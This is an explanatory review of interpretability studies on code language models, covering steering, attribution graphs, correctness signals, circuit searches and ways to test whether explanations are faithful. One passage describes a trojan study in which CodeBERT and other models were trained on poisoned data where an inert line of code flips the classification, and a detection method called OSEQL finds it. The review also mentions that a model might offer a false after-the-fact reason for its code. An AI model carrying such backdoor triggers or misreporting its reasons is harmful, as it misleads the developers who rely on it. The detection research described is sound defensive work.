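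The random sets match the chosen ones only in size. The score favours neurons with large activations and gradients, and removing those should do more damage than removing average ones, whatever language they are used for. The best evidence that the 315 neurons are specific to Go is therefore that the model could still write Python without them.

Yin and colleagues also tried an older method that picks neurons by how selectively they respond to each language. Removing the 1,260 neurons picked for Go lowered the Go result by less than a percentage point, and removing those picked for Java raised the Java result slightly. A neuron can therefore be active mainly on Java code without being necessary for writing Java.

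### Steering a model back to the right type

Python and TypeScript let programmers state what type of value a variable holds, as in `def is_palindrome(s: str)`. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied models that fill in missing types. They took GitHub programs for which a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other type annotations, one edit at a time, until the model made a mistake. None of these edits changes which type is correct. In one 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

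To make a steering vector, they ran the model on hundreds of original programs p⁺ and edited programs p⁻ and recorded the activations A just before the missing type. The vector for each layer is the average difference:

v = average of [A(p⁺) − A(p⁻)]

They added these vectors to five neighbouring layers while the model processed edited programs that were not used to make the vectors. The five models were Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B, Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, and StarCoderBase in sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each test set had 100 predictions that the model got wrong without steering. On TypeScript, steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors caused by a mixture of all the edits, and up to 80% of those caused by renaming types alone. Results on Python were similar.

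A vector that only pushed the model towards a common type such as `str` could not have done this, because no type appeared more than four times in a test set. Vectors made from TypeScript programs corrected Python errors nearly as well as those made from Python programs.

A random vector can also change an answer, so a 2024 version of the study compared the two. These are the shares of wrong Python types that each corrected:

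| Edits | 1B model: steering | 1B model: random | 7B model: steering | 7B model: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% |
| Delete annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% |

Steering corrects far more errors than adding a random vector when the edits renamed types, but only slightly more when they renamed variables. Random vectors probably correct some errors because the researchers stopped editing each program as soon as the model made a mistake, so many of the test programs may be borderline cases where a small change in any direction can restore the original answer.

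Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have learned a reliable way to work out types, but that these edits stop them from using it. Steering almost always helped more than putting two worked examples in the prompt, which supports their view that the ability is hard to trigger by prompting. The results for renamed types fit this conclusion well, but those for renamed variables could have a simpler explanation, that the model relied on the names and lost useful information when they changed.

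Some of the errors were also mild enough that the program would still pass the type checker, such as predicting `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written the more precise `Config`. Across the 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer errors where more of the original errors were of this kind (a correlation of −0.69). Steering helped the models find a valid type but did little to make the type more precise.

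### Attribution graphs

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in the model from these features, while a transcoder uses them to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

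An attribution graph uses these features to trace how a model arrived at its next token:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each feed-forward block with its transcoder, and add an error node for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. Draw an edge from each input token, active feature or error node to the later features and output tokens it influences.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

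The weight of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the effect that each unit of activation has on the target. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, but changing an early feature in a real run could alter them. An edge is therefore a prediction of what an intervention would do, and testing it requires carrying out the intervention.

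In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) used attribution graphs to infer whether generated code is correct without running it. They had Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small general-purpose model, write solutions to basic programming problems, then built a graph for each line of code. They summarized each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the density of the edges and the influence of the error nodes. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the line was correct.

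The usual measure for such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Language tested | CodeCircuit | Best other method | CodeCircuit trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.59 |

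CodeCircuit did much better than the other methods, which mostly used the model's output probabilities, when its classifier was trained and tested on the same programming language. Most of that advantage disappeared when the classifier was trained on a different language, which is weak support for the paper's claim that errors have a universal structure. The classifier would also be hard to use as an alarm, because to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it would have to flag 78% of the correct ones.

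The way the lines were labeled may explain part of CodeCircuit's success. GPT-4o judged the lines and was instructed to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, so wrong lines tend to come late in a program. Later lines also have more code before them, which usually means more active features in their graphs, so the classifier could do well partly by estimating how far into the program a line is. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the paper's explanation that longer programs give the method more to work with. Comparing CodeCircuit with a classifier given only the line number would help settle the question.

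The causal evidence is a single worked example. The model had written a binary search with the line `high = mid`, which can loop forever, instead of the correct `high = mid - 1`. The researchers found a feature in the graph that they interpreted as "greedy matching", and when they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They mention other successes from strengthening features but give no success rate. They also don't compare the result with suppressing a random feature, which might also have led the model to write such a common line of code. The intervention tests only one feature, while the classifier relies on properties of the whole graph, so the example doesn't establish that an unusual graph causes errors.

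### A sign of failure or a cause of it

An internal signal can predict failure without causing it. Suppose hard problems both activate a certain feature and lead to wrong code. The feature will predict errors, but suppressing it won't make the problems easier. Difficulty is the confounder, as function length was in the earlier examples.

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect programs. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by having each choose the correct program out of four. Using the direction, the models chose correctly 41% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 25% by chance.

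However, the correct programs were the datasets' reference solutions, and language models had written the incorrect ones, so the direction may partly separate reference code from machine-written code. Results from a simpler method suggest that the two kinds of code do differ. Choosing the program with the highest average token probability succeeded only about 5% of the time on the harder dataset, far worse than guessing, apparently because the models assigned higher probabilities to machine-written code even when it was wrong.

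A second experiment avoids this problem by ranking several programs that one model generated for the same task. On the harder dataset, choosing by the internal direction raised the share of correct answers by 51% in relative terms, compared with 33% for choosing at random from the same programs. Some of the signal therefore seems to concern correctness. This is useful for selecting code, but the experiments don't test whether changing the activations would improve the code.

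Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested both prediction and intervention on Gemma-2-2b. One feature predicted errors, but only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They describe it as reliable and report an F1 score of 0.82, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong programs that get flagged). But flagging every program would give the same score, because the model failed about 70% of the problems.

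Tahimic and Cheng then steered the model with a second feature, chosen because it was active mainly before correct solutions. This fixed 4.0% of the wrong programs and broke 14.7% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 problems, the model would gain about 28 correct solutions and lose about 44. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the first feature predicts an error, but at the reported precision and recall, that feature would flag about 98% of programs for steering.

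Preventing the model from using the steering direction broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. The paper reasonably concludes that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the result doesn't show that the direction represents correctness, because the model often produced only comments or nothing at all. It may have lost whatever makes it start writing code.

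They also found that steering towards correct code increased attention to the test cases in the prompt, and recommend putting test examples ahead of long descriptions. Attention alone is weak evidence for that advice. Removing the tests or the description from the prompt and comparing pass rates would check it directly.

The most careful comparison is in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, September 2026), a study of six diffusion models. These models start with a masked program and fill it in over several steps, so an internal warning could in principle arrive while the code can still change. To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem. At each model's best layer, a direction in the activations ranked the passing attempt higher 68% to 82% of the time. In one model, it also separated programs that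 differed only by a small edit, such as `<` to `<=`, though less well, at 67% to 69%.

The model's confidence did about as well as the internal direction. For DiffuCoder-7B, the internal direction scored 0.842 and confidence scored 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, confidence did slightly better, at 0.703 against 0.677. The DiffuCoder-7B comparison covers only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same data they report, which inflates the internal direction's scores.

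Steering DiffuCoder gave these pass rates:

| Direction added | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Pushing towards failure harms the code far more than a random push of the same size, so the direction does affect the code. But pushing the other way doesn't repair any code. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of whether code is right or wrong is too coarse to fix a program. One program may need a different loop condition and another may lack an update, and a direction averaged over both contains neither correction.

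*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports the opposite result for two Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Adding a correctness direction raised their pass rates by up to 15.6% and 11.0%, and subtracting it lowered them by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. The models and steering methods differ, so both results could be right. These figures are maximums, and a search over many layers and strengths will usually find some gain by chance, so the best combination has to be tested on new problems to show that its effect is real.

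| Study | Prediction of correctness | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Picks the right program of four 41–61% of the time | None measured |
| Tahimic and Cheng | AUROC of about 0.6 | Fixes 4.0% of wrong programs, breaks 14.7% of correct ones |
| He, Zhao and colleagues | AUROC of 0.68–0.80 | One corrected program |
| Miglani and colleagues | AUROC of 0.68–0.82 within a problem | No dependable gain |
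| *Interpreting Code Correctness* | Not compared here | Gains of up to 15.6% |

There is fairly good evidence that small code models contain some information about whether their code will be correct, but much weaker evidence that this information determines correctness. A developer who only wants a warning about possible errors may find the model's output probabilities just as useful.

### Looking for a Python circuit

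Code models often write Python when nobody has specified a language. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues asked whether a small group of components, known as a circuit, produces this habit. They ran 55 settings, each a combination of a model, a target language (Rust, C# or PHP), a set of prompts and a limit on the number of components. For each one, the search worked as follows:

1. Ablate each attention head and feed-forward block on the target-language prompts, and keep the 12 or 40 whose removal lowers Δ the most.
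2. Patch each of these into the Python run, and rank them by how far they move Δ towards the target language.
3. Add them to the circuit in that order until it produces 90% of the effect of the whole set.
4. Compare the circuit with 30 random sets of the same number of components.

A circuit counted as specific if it moved Δ towards the target language and its effect differed significantly from that of the random sets, after correction for the number of tests. Without the random sets, any group of components that moved Δ might look like the source of the habit, even if another group of the same size could have moved it as much.

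Keeping 12 components produced a specific circuit in 1 of 15 settings (five models and three languages). Keeping 40 produced one in 6 of the same 15 settings. A researcher who tried only 12 would probably conclude, as an earlier version of the study did, that the preference isn't located anywhere in particular.

The larger search may find more because it depends less on the first step. Ablation ranks a component low if it has a backup, even when copying its activations into another run would have a large effect. This may be why the three neighbouring feed-forward blocks at the core of one of the largest circuits, in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for PHP, were missed.

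Specific circuits can also be unimportant. The six circuits moved Δ by 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.61 and 1.25, while the gap between the Python and target-language prompts was about 1.5 to 1.8. Four of the circuits each account for less than 5% of the gap.

The random sets are probably also easy to beat. The circuits consisted mostly of feed-forward blocks, but 97% of CodeLlama-7B's components are attention heads. If the random sets were drawn from all the components, they would contain mostly heads, and a single feed-forward block could beat them just because it is a larger part of the model. The test would be stricter if the random sets matched the circuits in the type of component as well as the number.

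Some circuits had the opposite of the expected effect. Copying activations from C# prompts into CodeLlama-7B's run on Python prompts increased its preference for Python by 0.41. All five significant results of this kind came from searches that had failed to find a small circuit and returned every candidate. Kumar and colleagues point out that activations from late layers are specific to the prompt that produced them, so inserting them into a run on another prompt creates a state the model would never reach by itself. They treat such a result as a sign that the search failed.

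### The same measurement on natural code

The prompts mattered even more than the number of components. The gap in Δ between the two prompts in a pair was about 1.6 for prompts like the `add` example, but only about 0.01 when Kumar and colleagues repeated the measurement on ordinary functions from a public dataset. Those functions break off where the next token is unlikely to be a keyword such as `def` or `fn`, so the model gives almost no probability to either set of tokens.

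Neither figure is a good estimate of how strongly the models prefer Python. In the `add` example, both prompts name the language, so a model with no preference would still have a gap near 2 if it always followed the label. The gap was 12% larger after instruction tuning, perhaps because tuned models follow labels better. A more direct test used ten plain requests with no language label. Δ leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, but only slightly in most models, from about −0.01 for CodeLlama-7B to −0.39 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

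Patching the circuits into a Python prompt made the target language more likely than Python in 2 of 45 settings. Steering made a target-language token the most likely next token in 9 of 45, but often only at strengths that damaged the output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, steering towards C# worked cleanly at a strength of 2, but at 4 it put C# syntax into unrelated answers, including a translation from English to French.

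Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) had more success in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. Steering substantially increased the use of a chosen language or library in three open models, and often had an effect even when the prompt asked for something else. They tested every layer to choose one, added a vector to that whole layer's activations, and mainly used prompts that named no language, whereas Kumar and colleagues steered only selected components, against a prompt that explicitly asked for Python.

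The two studies are therefore compatible. A layer's activations combine the outputs of all earlier components, so adding a vector there can change the model's choice even if no small group of components is responsible for it. Successful steering is evidence that someone can control a behaviour, but only weak evidence of where in the model it originates.

Anyone who claims to have located a behaviour should therefore report how many components the search could keep, which prompts it used, what the result was compared with and how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces. Kumar and colleagues recommend repeating the search with a range of limits and reporting all the results, though they tried only two. The same advice applies to the Go neurons, since a cut-off other than 1.5 would have produced a different set. Removing these neurons still had a large effect on Go and little on Python,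 which is stronger evidence than a small but significant shift in one token's probability.

### From a component to a reason

All of these experiments need the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on closed models. Most of the models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and even the largest, a diffusion model with about 102 billion, is far behind today's leading models. The circuits also had little in common from one model to the next, which makes them less likely to apply to a much larger one.

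Long inputs are another obstacle. CodeCircuit needs a separate graph for every line, and it was applied only to prompts of at most 550 characters, about the length of a short function.

Even a well-tested result may not help a programmer. "The feed-forward block in layer 9 favoured Rust" doesn't identify anything in the code to check or change. An attribution graph can in principle trace a feature back to the input tokens that activated it, but someone still has to interpret the feature, and a label such as "greedy matching" may be wrong. In the type-prediction example, the useful explanation for the programmer is that the model predicted `Repository` because `config` had been renamed `__tmp0`. The programmer can test that by renaming the variable back, without access to the weights.

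The steering experiment is more useful to people who build or adapt the model. It suggests that the model could often have predicted the right type despite the new name, so training it on programs with unusual names might help more than teaching it about types from the beginning.

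## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Both an interpretation such as "greedy matching" and a list of highlighted lines can be wrong. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's prediction, while plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. Someone can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

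### Why experts can't settle the question

Suppose a detector has learned that code marked `/* legacy */` is often vulnerable, and it flags a function that contains this comment and an unsafe `strcpy`. One explainer (a method that produces explanations) highlights the `strcpy`, and another highlights the comment. Deleting the comment removes the warning, but replacing `strcpy` with a safe copy doesn't. The second explanation is therefore the faithful one, although a security specialist would choose the first.

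A security specialist knows what makes a function unsafe, but not what the vulnerability detector relied on. An explanation's agreement with specialists is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the detector relies on the same code that they do, and the explanation is usually meant to check whether it does. A script that highlighted every `strcpy` call without running the detector would also often agree with specialists.

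In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers checked 210 explanations that GPT-5.4 had written about 30 functions. One reviewer rated 97.6% of them fully correct, and the other 99.5%. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the figures were 58% and 66%. These ratings measure how accurately the explanations describe the code, but they don't show why a separate detector flagged it.

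Disagreement with experts is just as hard to interpret. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in the program curl that developers fixed by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. A detector called Reveal correctly flagged the function, but none of five explainers highlighted that line. The explainers may have missed that Reveal relied on the line, or Reveal may have relied on something else. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) recommends choosing a reliable explainer first, so that disagreement with experts is more likely to reflect a fault in the detector.

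### The keep-only and remove tests

Let p(x) be the probability of the original prediction on the full input x, r the rationale, and x \ r the input without the rationale. The two basic tests of faithfulness are:

keep-only drop = p(x) − p(r)

remove drop = p(x) − p(x \ r)

A small keep-only drop means the rationale is nearly sufficient, and a large remove drop means it is necessary. Researchers often call the keep-only drop "sufficiency" and the remove drop "comprehensiveness".

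Suppose the predicted probability is 0.90 for the original code, 0.85 with only the rationale, and 0.80 without it. The keep-only drop is 0.05 and the remove drop is 0.10, so the rationale is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. This suggests that the code contains redundant clues, like the two unsafe calls in `greet`. To check, one can search the remaining code for a second rationale and remove both. If the probability falls to 0.15, the clues were redundant.

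This reading assumes that the model would give a low probability to an input with no clues. The table shows how much depends on that assumption:

| | Empty function scores 0.10 | Empty function scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the whole input | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Share of the effect that the rationale keeps | 0.75 / 0.80 = 94% | 0.05 / 0.10 = 50% |
| Share lost when the rationale is removed | 0.10 / 0.80 = 13% | 0.10 / 0.10 = 100% |

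If an empty function scores 0.80, removing the rationale removes everything the code contributed to the score. The rationale is then necessary but only half sufficient, even though the three original numbers are unchanged.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines sufficiency and necessity into one score with the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For 94% and 13%, the score is about 0.23. An accurate description of one of two redundant clues would also score low, so a low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong. Reporting sufficiency and necessity separately avoids this problem.

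### Comparing explanations of equal size

An explanation that highlights 60 of 100 tokens will usually do better on both tests than one that highlights five, because it covers more of the input. A fair comparison has every explainer highlight the same number of tokens and includes random selections of that size. If removing the five highlighted tokens lowers the score by 0.30, and removing five random tokens lowers it by 0.28 on average, the explanation is barely better than a random selection.

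Random selections should also contain the same types of token as the explanation, just as random circuits should match the circuits they are compared with. Most tokens chosen at random from a program are brackets, commas and other common symbols, so a list of variable names might score higher than a random selection even if the model relied on different names.

Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which ranges from 0 to 1, instead of applying a cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this brings back the problem of size, because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the input. They therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the input. For example, scores of 0.81,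 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6.

Huang and Chan compared explainers for Llama and Mistral models on text tasks. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well in tests that removed high-scoring tokens, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept only those tokens. An explainer that is good at finding necessary inputs may therefore not be the best at finding sufficient ones.

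### Inputs the model was never trained on

Both tests, like delta debugging, can produce code that doesn't resemble anything in the training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes the same problem for graphs with deleted edges. Keeping tokens at random, as in the tests with continuous scores, doesn't fully solve this, because a function with half its tokens blanked out is still unnatural.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a particular family of interventions if it meets two conditions:

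1. The scores predict the measured effects of those interventions to within a set tolerance.
2. Training has prepared the model for the changed inputs.

Suppose an explainer gives a comment a score of 0.30, and masking the comment lowers the probability by 0.27. The difference is 0.03, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the score meets the first condition. It meets the second if the model's training included masked text. CodeQ's fine-tuning on partial inputs was meant to ensure this.

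Under this definition, an explanation can be faithful for one kind of change but not another. Gradient-based scores estimate the effect of a tiny change to a token's internal representation, so they may not accurately predict the effect of deleting the token. A developer who wants to know whether renaming a variable changes the model's prediction should test the explanation by renaming the variable.

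### Stability and agreement

Renaming variables or reformatting a function shouldn't change what it does. If the model's score also stays about the same, a good explanation will normally highlight the same parts of the code as before. For example, an explainer's top five tokens might be `strcpy`, `buf`, `name`, `char` and `16`. After `buf` is renamed to `b` and `name` to `n`, the new top five might be `strcpy`, `b`, `n`, `char` and `return`. Once the old names are matched to the new ones, four of the six distinct tokens are on both lists, an overlap of 0.67.

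That figure needs a baseline, because explainers that use random sampling can give different results for the same input. If two runs on the unchanged function overlap by only 0.70, renaming has made almost no difference.

This test can reveal an explainer that is too noisy to use. It can't show whether a change in the explanation comes from the explainer or from the model, which may have switched to a different clue after the renaming. It also doesn't detect consistent errors, since an explainer that always highlighted the first line would be perfectly stable.

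Comparing several explainers has similar limits. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of four common methods applied to the same review classification. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in between. These scores can't all be right about whether the name mattered, unless the methods define importance differently. For instance, a method that looks for sufficient tokens may correctly give different scores from one that looks for necessary tokens.

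Explanation methods may agree because they share a bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods favoured some words and positions even in models that had no reason to associate particular words or positions with a label. Two methods that favour early tokens, for example, could both highlight the first line of every function.

### Randomising the model

If an explanation reflects what a model learned, destroying what it learned should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turns this into a test of the explainer:

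1. Explain a prediction of the trained model.
2. Replace the model's weights with random numbers, either all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer while the rest stay intact.
3. Explain the same input again and compare the two results.

In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two popular methods for images, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, whose results barely depended on the weights. It also describes a version of this test that trains a second model on shuffled labels, which resembles the placebo test in do_code.

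The script that highlights every `strcpy` would fail this test, although it would do well in a comparison with specialists. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because an explainer that turned the weights into meaningless scores would also give different results for a random model.

The outcome also depends on the test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided and ordinary backpropagation passed. The choice of test data could matter for code too. If a function has only one unusual token, an explainer may highlight it for both the trained and the random model, even if the trained model does rely on it. The test should therefore include functions with several features that could affect the prediction.

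### Planting the right answer

The tests so far can't compare an explanation with the truth, because nobody knows what the model relied on. Bastings and colleagues get around this by making a model learn a known shortcut:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the token `#0` means negative and `#1` means positive".
2. Insert these tokens into copies of some training examples, and set each copy's label by the rule.
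3. Train one model on the original data and another on the data with the added examples.
4. Test both on new examples in which only the rule determines the label.
5. Run each explainer on the second model and check how highly it ranks the planted tokens.

Step 4 confirms that the second model uses the shortcut. In experiments on text classifiers, models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on the new examples, while models trained without it were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. The two kinds of model performed almost equally well on ordinary text.

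They used two measures. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear in the explainer's top k. Mean rank is the average position of the last planted token in the explainer's ranking. If a shortcut has two tokens and an explainer ranks them 1st and 7th, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 7.

Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts. A method that other researchers had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, a 2018 language model. Details such as whether a method starts from probabilities or from raw scores could make a large difference, so a good result for one version of an explainer may not hold for another version with the same name.

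In *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) trained CodeBERT and four other models on data in which code containing a line that does nothing, such as `int capacity = 5333;`, had the wrong label. In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a C function as vulnerable, but classified the same function as safe when it contained the line.

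The OSEQL method deletes one line at a time and looks for a deletion that reverses the prediction and changes the score far more than the other deletions do. It identified the planted line in over 90% of cases for all five models, and in every case for CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5. However, roughly a third of the inputs it flagged probably had no planted line, since its F1 score for deciding whether an input contained one averaged 77.5%, with almost 100% recall.

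Those false alarms may still be faithful explanations. Deleting a bracket from a clean function may reverse the prediction, even though nobody planted the bracket as a trigger.

Finding a planted shortcut is good evidence that an explainer can find that kind of cause. OSEQL's results don't show that it would find two redundant lines or a property of the whole function, such as its length. Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong, so an explainer that finds them may still miss a feature that changes the score only slightly. Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to prompts, which tests for the opposite error, giving weight to something that had no effect.

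### Ten explainers for vulnerability detectors

Cheng and colleagues tested ten explainers on seven vulnerability detectors, all small networks that predate today's large models. Five of the explainers were for detectors that process code as a sequence of tokens, and the other five for detectors that process it as a graph. They used artificial programs from the SARD collection and real functions with known vulnerabilities, and explained only the functions that the detectors had correctly flagged.

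For each explanation, they measured how far the vulnerability score fell when they altered the highlighted parts. They also measured how much of the code in the lines that the fix had changed was covered by the explanation. These are the results for SySeVR, a sequence-based detector, on the artificial programs, with five tokens per explanation:

| Explainer | Fall in the score | Share of tokens covered in the fixed lines |
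|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.81 | 17% |
| LRP | 0.64 | 14% |
| SHAP | 0.62 | 19% |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 15% |
| DeepLift | 0.39 | 20% |
| Random tokens | 0.09 | 11% |
| Highest possible coverage | – | 68% |

Of the five methods, LIME found the tokens with the greatest effect on SySeVR. DeepLift found those with the smallest effect but covered the fixed lines best, so a comparison with expert labels alone would have ranked it first. LIME has an advantage in the first column because it calculates its scores by altering parts of the input and measuring the result.

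On real functions, altering the five tokens LIME selected lowered the SySeVR detector's score by 0.21, compared with 0.01 for random tokens. Yet LIME's selection covered only 2% of the tokens in the fixed lines, the same as random selection.

Other evidence suggests that the problem lies partly in the detectors. When Cheng and colleagues repaired some of the vulnerable functions by hand, the detectors still flagged many of them, but gave fewer false alarms on the repairs already in the dataset. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise familiar repairs rather than the vulnerabilities themselves, which is consistent with the gap between ordinary and signal-aware recall. Comparing explanations with real fixes, as Chu and colleagues did, therefore measures whether an explanation helps to locate a flaw, but not whether it is faithful.

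The results for graph-based detectors show why comparison with random selections is essential. On the real functions, keeping only a few random nodes preserved most of the detectors' scores, so every explainer looked good on the keep-only test. This resembles the earlier case in which an empty function scores 0.80. Removing random nodes also hardly changed the scores, and Cheng and colleagues sensibly relied on the remove test rather than the keep-only test.

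No explainer did best in every test. LIME did best on SySeVR and on VulDeePecker, another sequence-based detector, but it did slightly worse than LRP and gradient × input on TokenLSTM with artificial programs when each explanation had five tokens. An explainer that ranks highly in a published comparison may therefore not work as well on a team's own detector.

### Removing tokens from programs to be rewritten

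Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, ran the remove test on models that repair, revise, translate or write code. They studied eight small models and used a gradient-based version of SHAP to explain the three best, CodeT5, CodeReviewer and CodeT5+. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expected code exactly.

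If SHAP scores are right, replacing the tokens with the lowest scores should do little harm to a model's accuracy. One experiment tested this with CodeT5+ on the task of revising Java methods of fewer than 50 tokens from Android projects. Accuracy fell from 15.2% to 9.19% when one token was replaced with a placeholder, to 3% with five replaced, and to zero with ten.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models aren't robust, but scoring by exact match could also explain much of the fall in accuracy. The revised method usually repeats most of the original. If the expected code contains a variable name that was replaced by a placeholder in the input, the model has to guess that name to get an exact match, even if the name didn't influence the rest of the revision. Measuring the probability of the other output tokens would show whether removing the name affected them too.

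The next test compared removing the five tokens with the lowest SHAP scores, five random tokens and the five with the highest scores. On the Android methods, CodeT5+'s accuracy was 3% without the lowest-scoring tokens and almost zero without the random or highest-scoring ones. This suggests that SHAP could identify relatively unimportant tokens, but the accuracy was too close to zero to show whether the highest-scoring tokens mattered more than random ones. On a set of short bug fixes and a set of written requests, removing the highest-scoring tokens did much more harm than removing random ones, which is better evidence for SHAP.

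The study also found that identifiers and keywords had higher SHAP scores than operators and separators. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models recognise the structure of code. However, the models often returned the input unchanged, even though the expected code always differed from it. CodeT5+ did so for 21% of the Android methods, and T5, a general-purpose text model, for 78%. A model that copies `setTitle` from the input will depend heavily on `setTitle`, whether or not it recognises that this is a method name.

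The results are harder to generalise when the test data overlaps with the training data. More than 20% of the test inputs in the code review datasets from Android and two other sources also appeared in the training data. CodeT5+'s accuracy in translating C# to Java fell from 70.6% to 53.1% when Liu and colleagues excluded test inputs that closely resembled training examples. An explanation of a memorised answer may be faithful, but it is a poor guide to how the model handles new code. Explainer tests should therefore use code that the model hasn't seen.

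### Reasons that a model writes itself

A developer can simply ask a model why it wrote something. Suppose a model calls `md5` in the `digest` example and explains that the comment mentions a legacy cache. This is a claim about cause and effect, and the developer can test it as follows:

1. Identify the factor that the model named, here the word "legacy".
2. Change only that factor, for example by replacing "legacy" with "new".
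3. Have the model complete both versions many times in new conversations, without showing it the explanation.
4. Do the same with a control edit of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "checksum" with "digest".

Suppose the model calls `md5` in 60 of 100 completions of the original, 30 after the change and 58 after the control edit. The difference between the original and the change is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 17 to 43, so the word "legacy" very probably influenced the choice. If the model had still called `md5` 59 times after the change, "legacy" would not have been necessary. It could still be one of several redundant reasons, so the next test would be to change every reason the model gave together.

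The developer should also change a few factors that the model didn't mention. If renaming the file also halves the number of `md5` calls, the stated reason is true but incomplete.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a test that changes the explanation instead of the input. The model answers a question with its own explanation as supporting text, then edits the explanation to support a different answer. If the model gives the new answer when it reads the edited explanation in a new session, the original explanation counts as faithful. But this mainly measures whether the model follows the text it reads. A model that picked `md5` out of habit could generate a false reason afterwards and still pass the test by changing its answer when given a different reason.

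Coding agents also explain what was wrong with a program. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) turns such explanations into conditions that a computer can check. If an agent says that a function fails when it receives an empty list, the condition might be `len(items) == 0`. In AutoCodeSherpa's evaluation, a condition that describes the faulty state counts as correct only if it is true in every test that the bug causes to fail and false in every test that passes with or without the bug. This is much stricter than asking whether the explanation sounds right, but several different conditions may meet this standard if there are few tests.

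Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplainBench*, a study by the National University of Singapore and Zhejiang University for the ASE 2026 software engineering conference, tested agents' explanations of their own patches. They gave each explanation to another language model, which had to use it to answer multiple-choice questions. The correct answers came from running the code:

| | Intended behaviour | Actual effect of the patch |
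|---|---|---|
| Whole program | Fill in a hidden check in a test | Predict the test's result before and after the patch |
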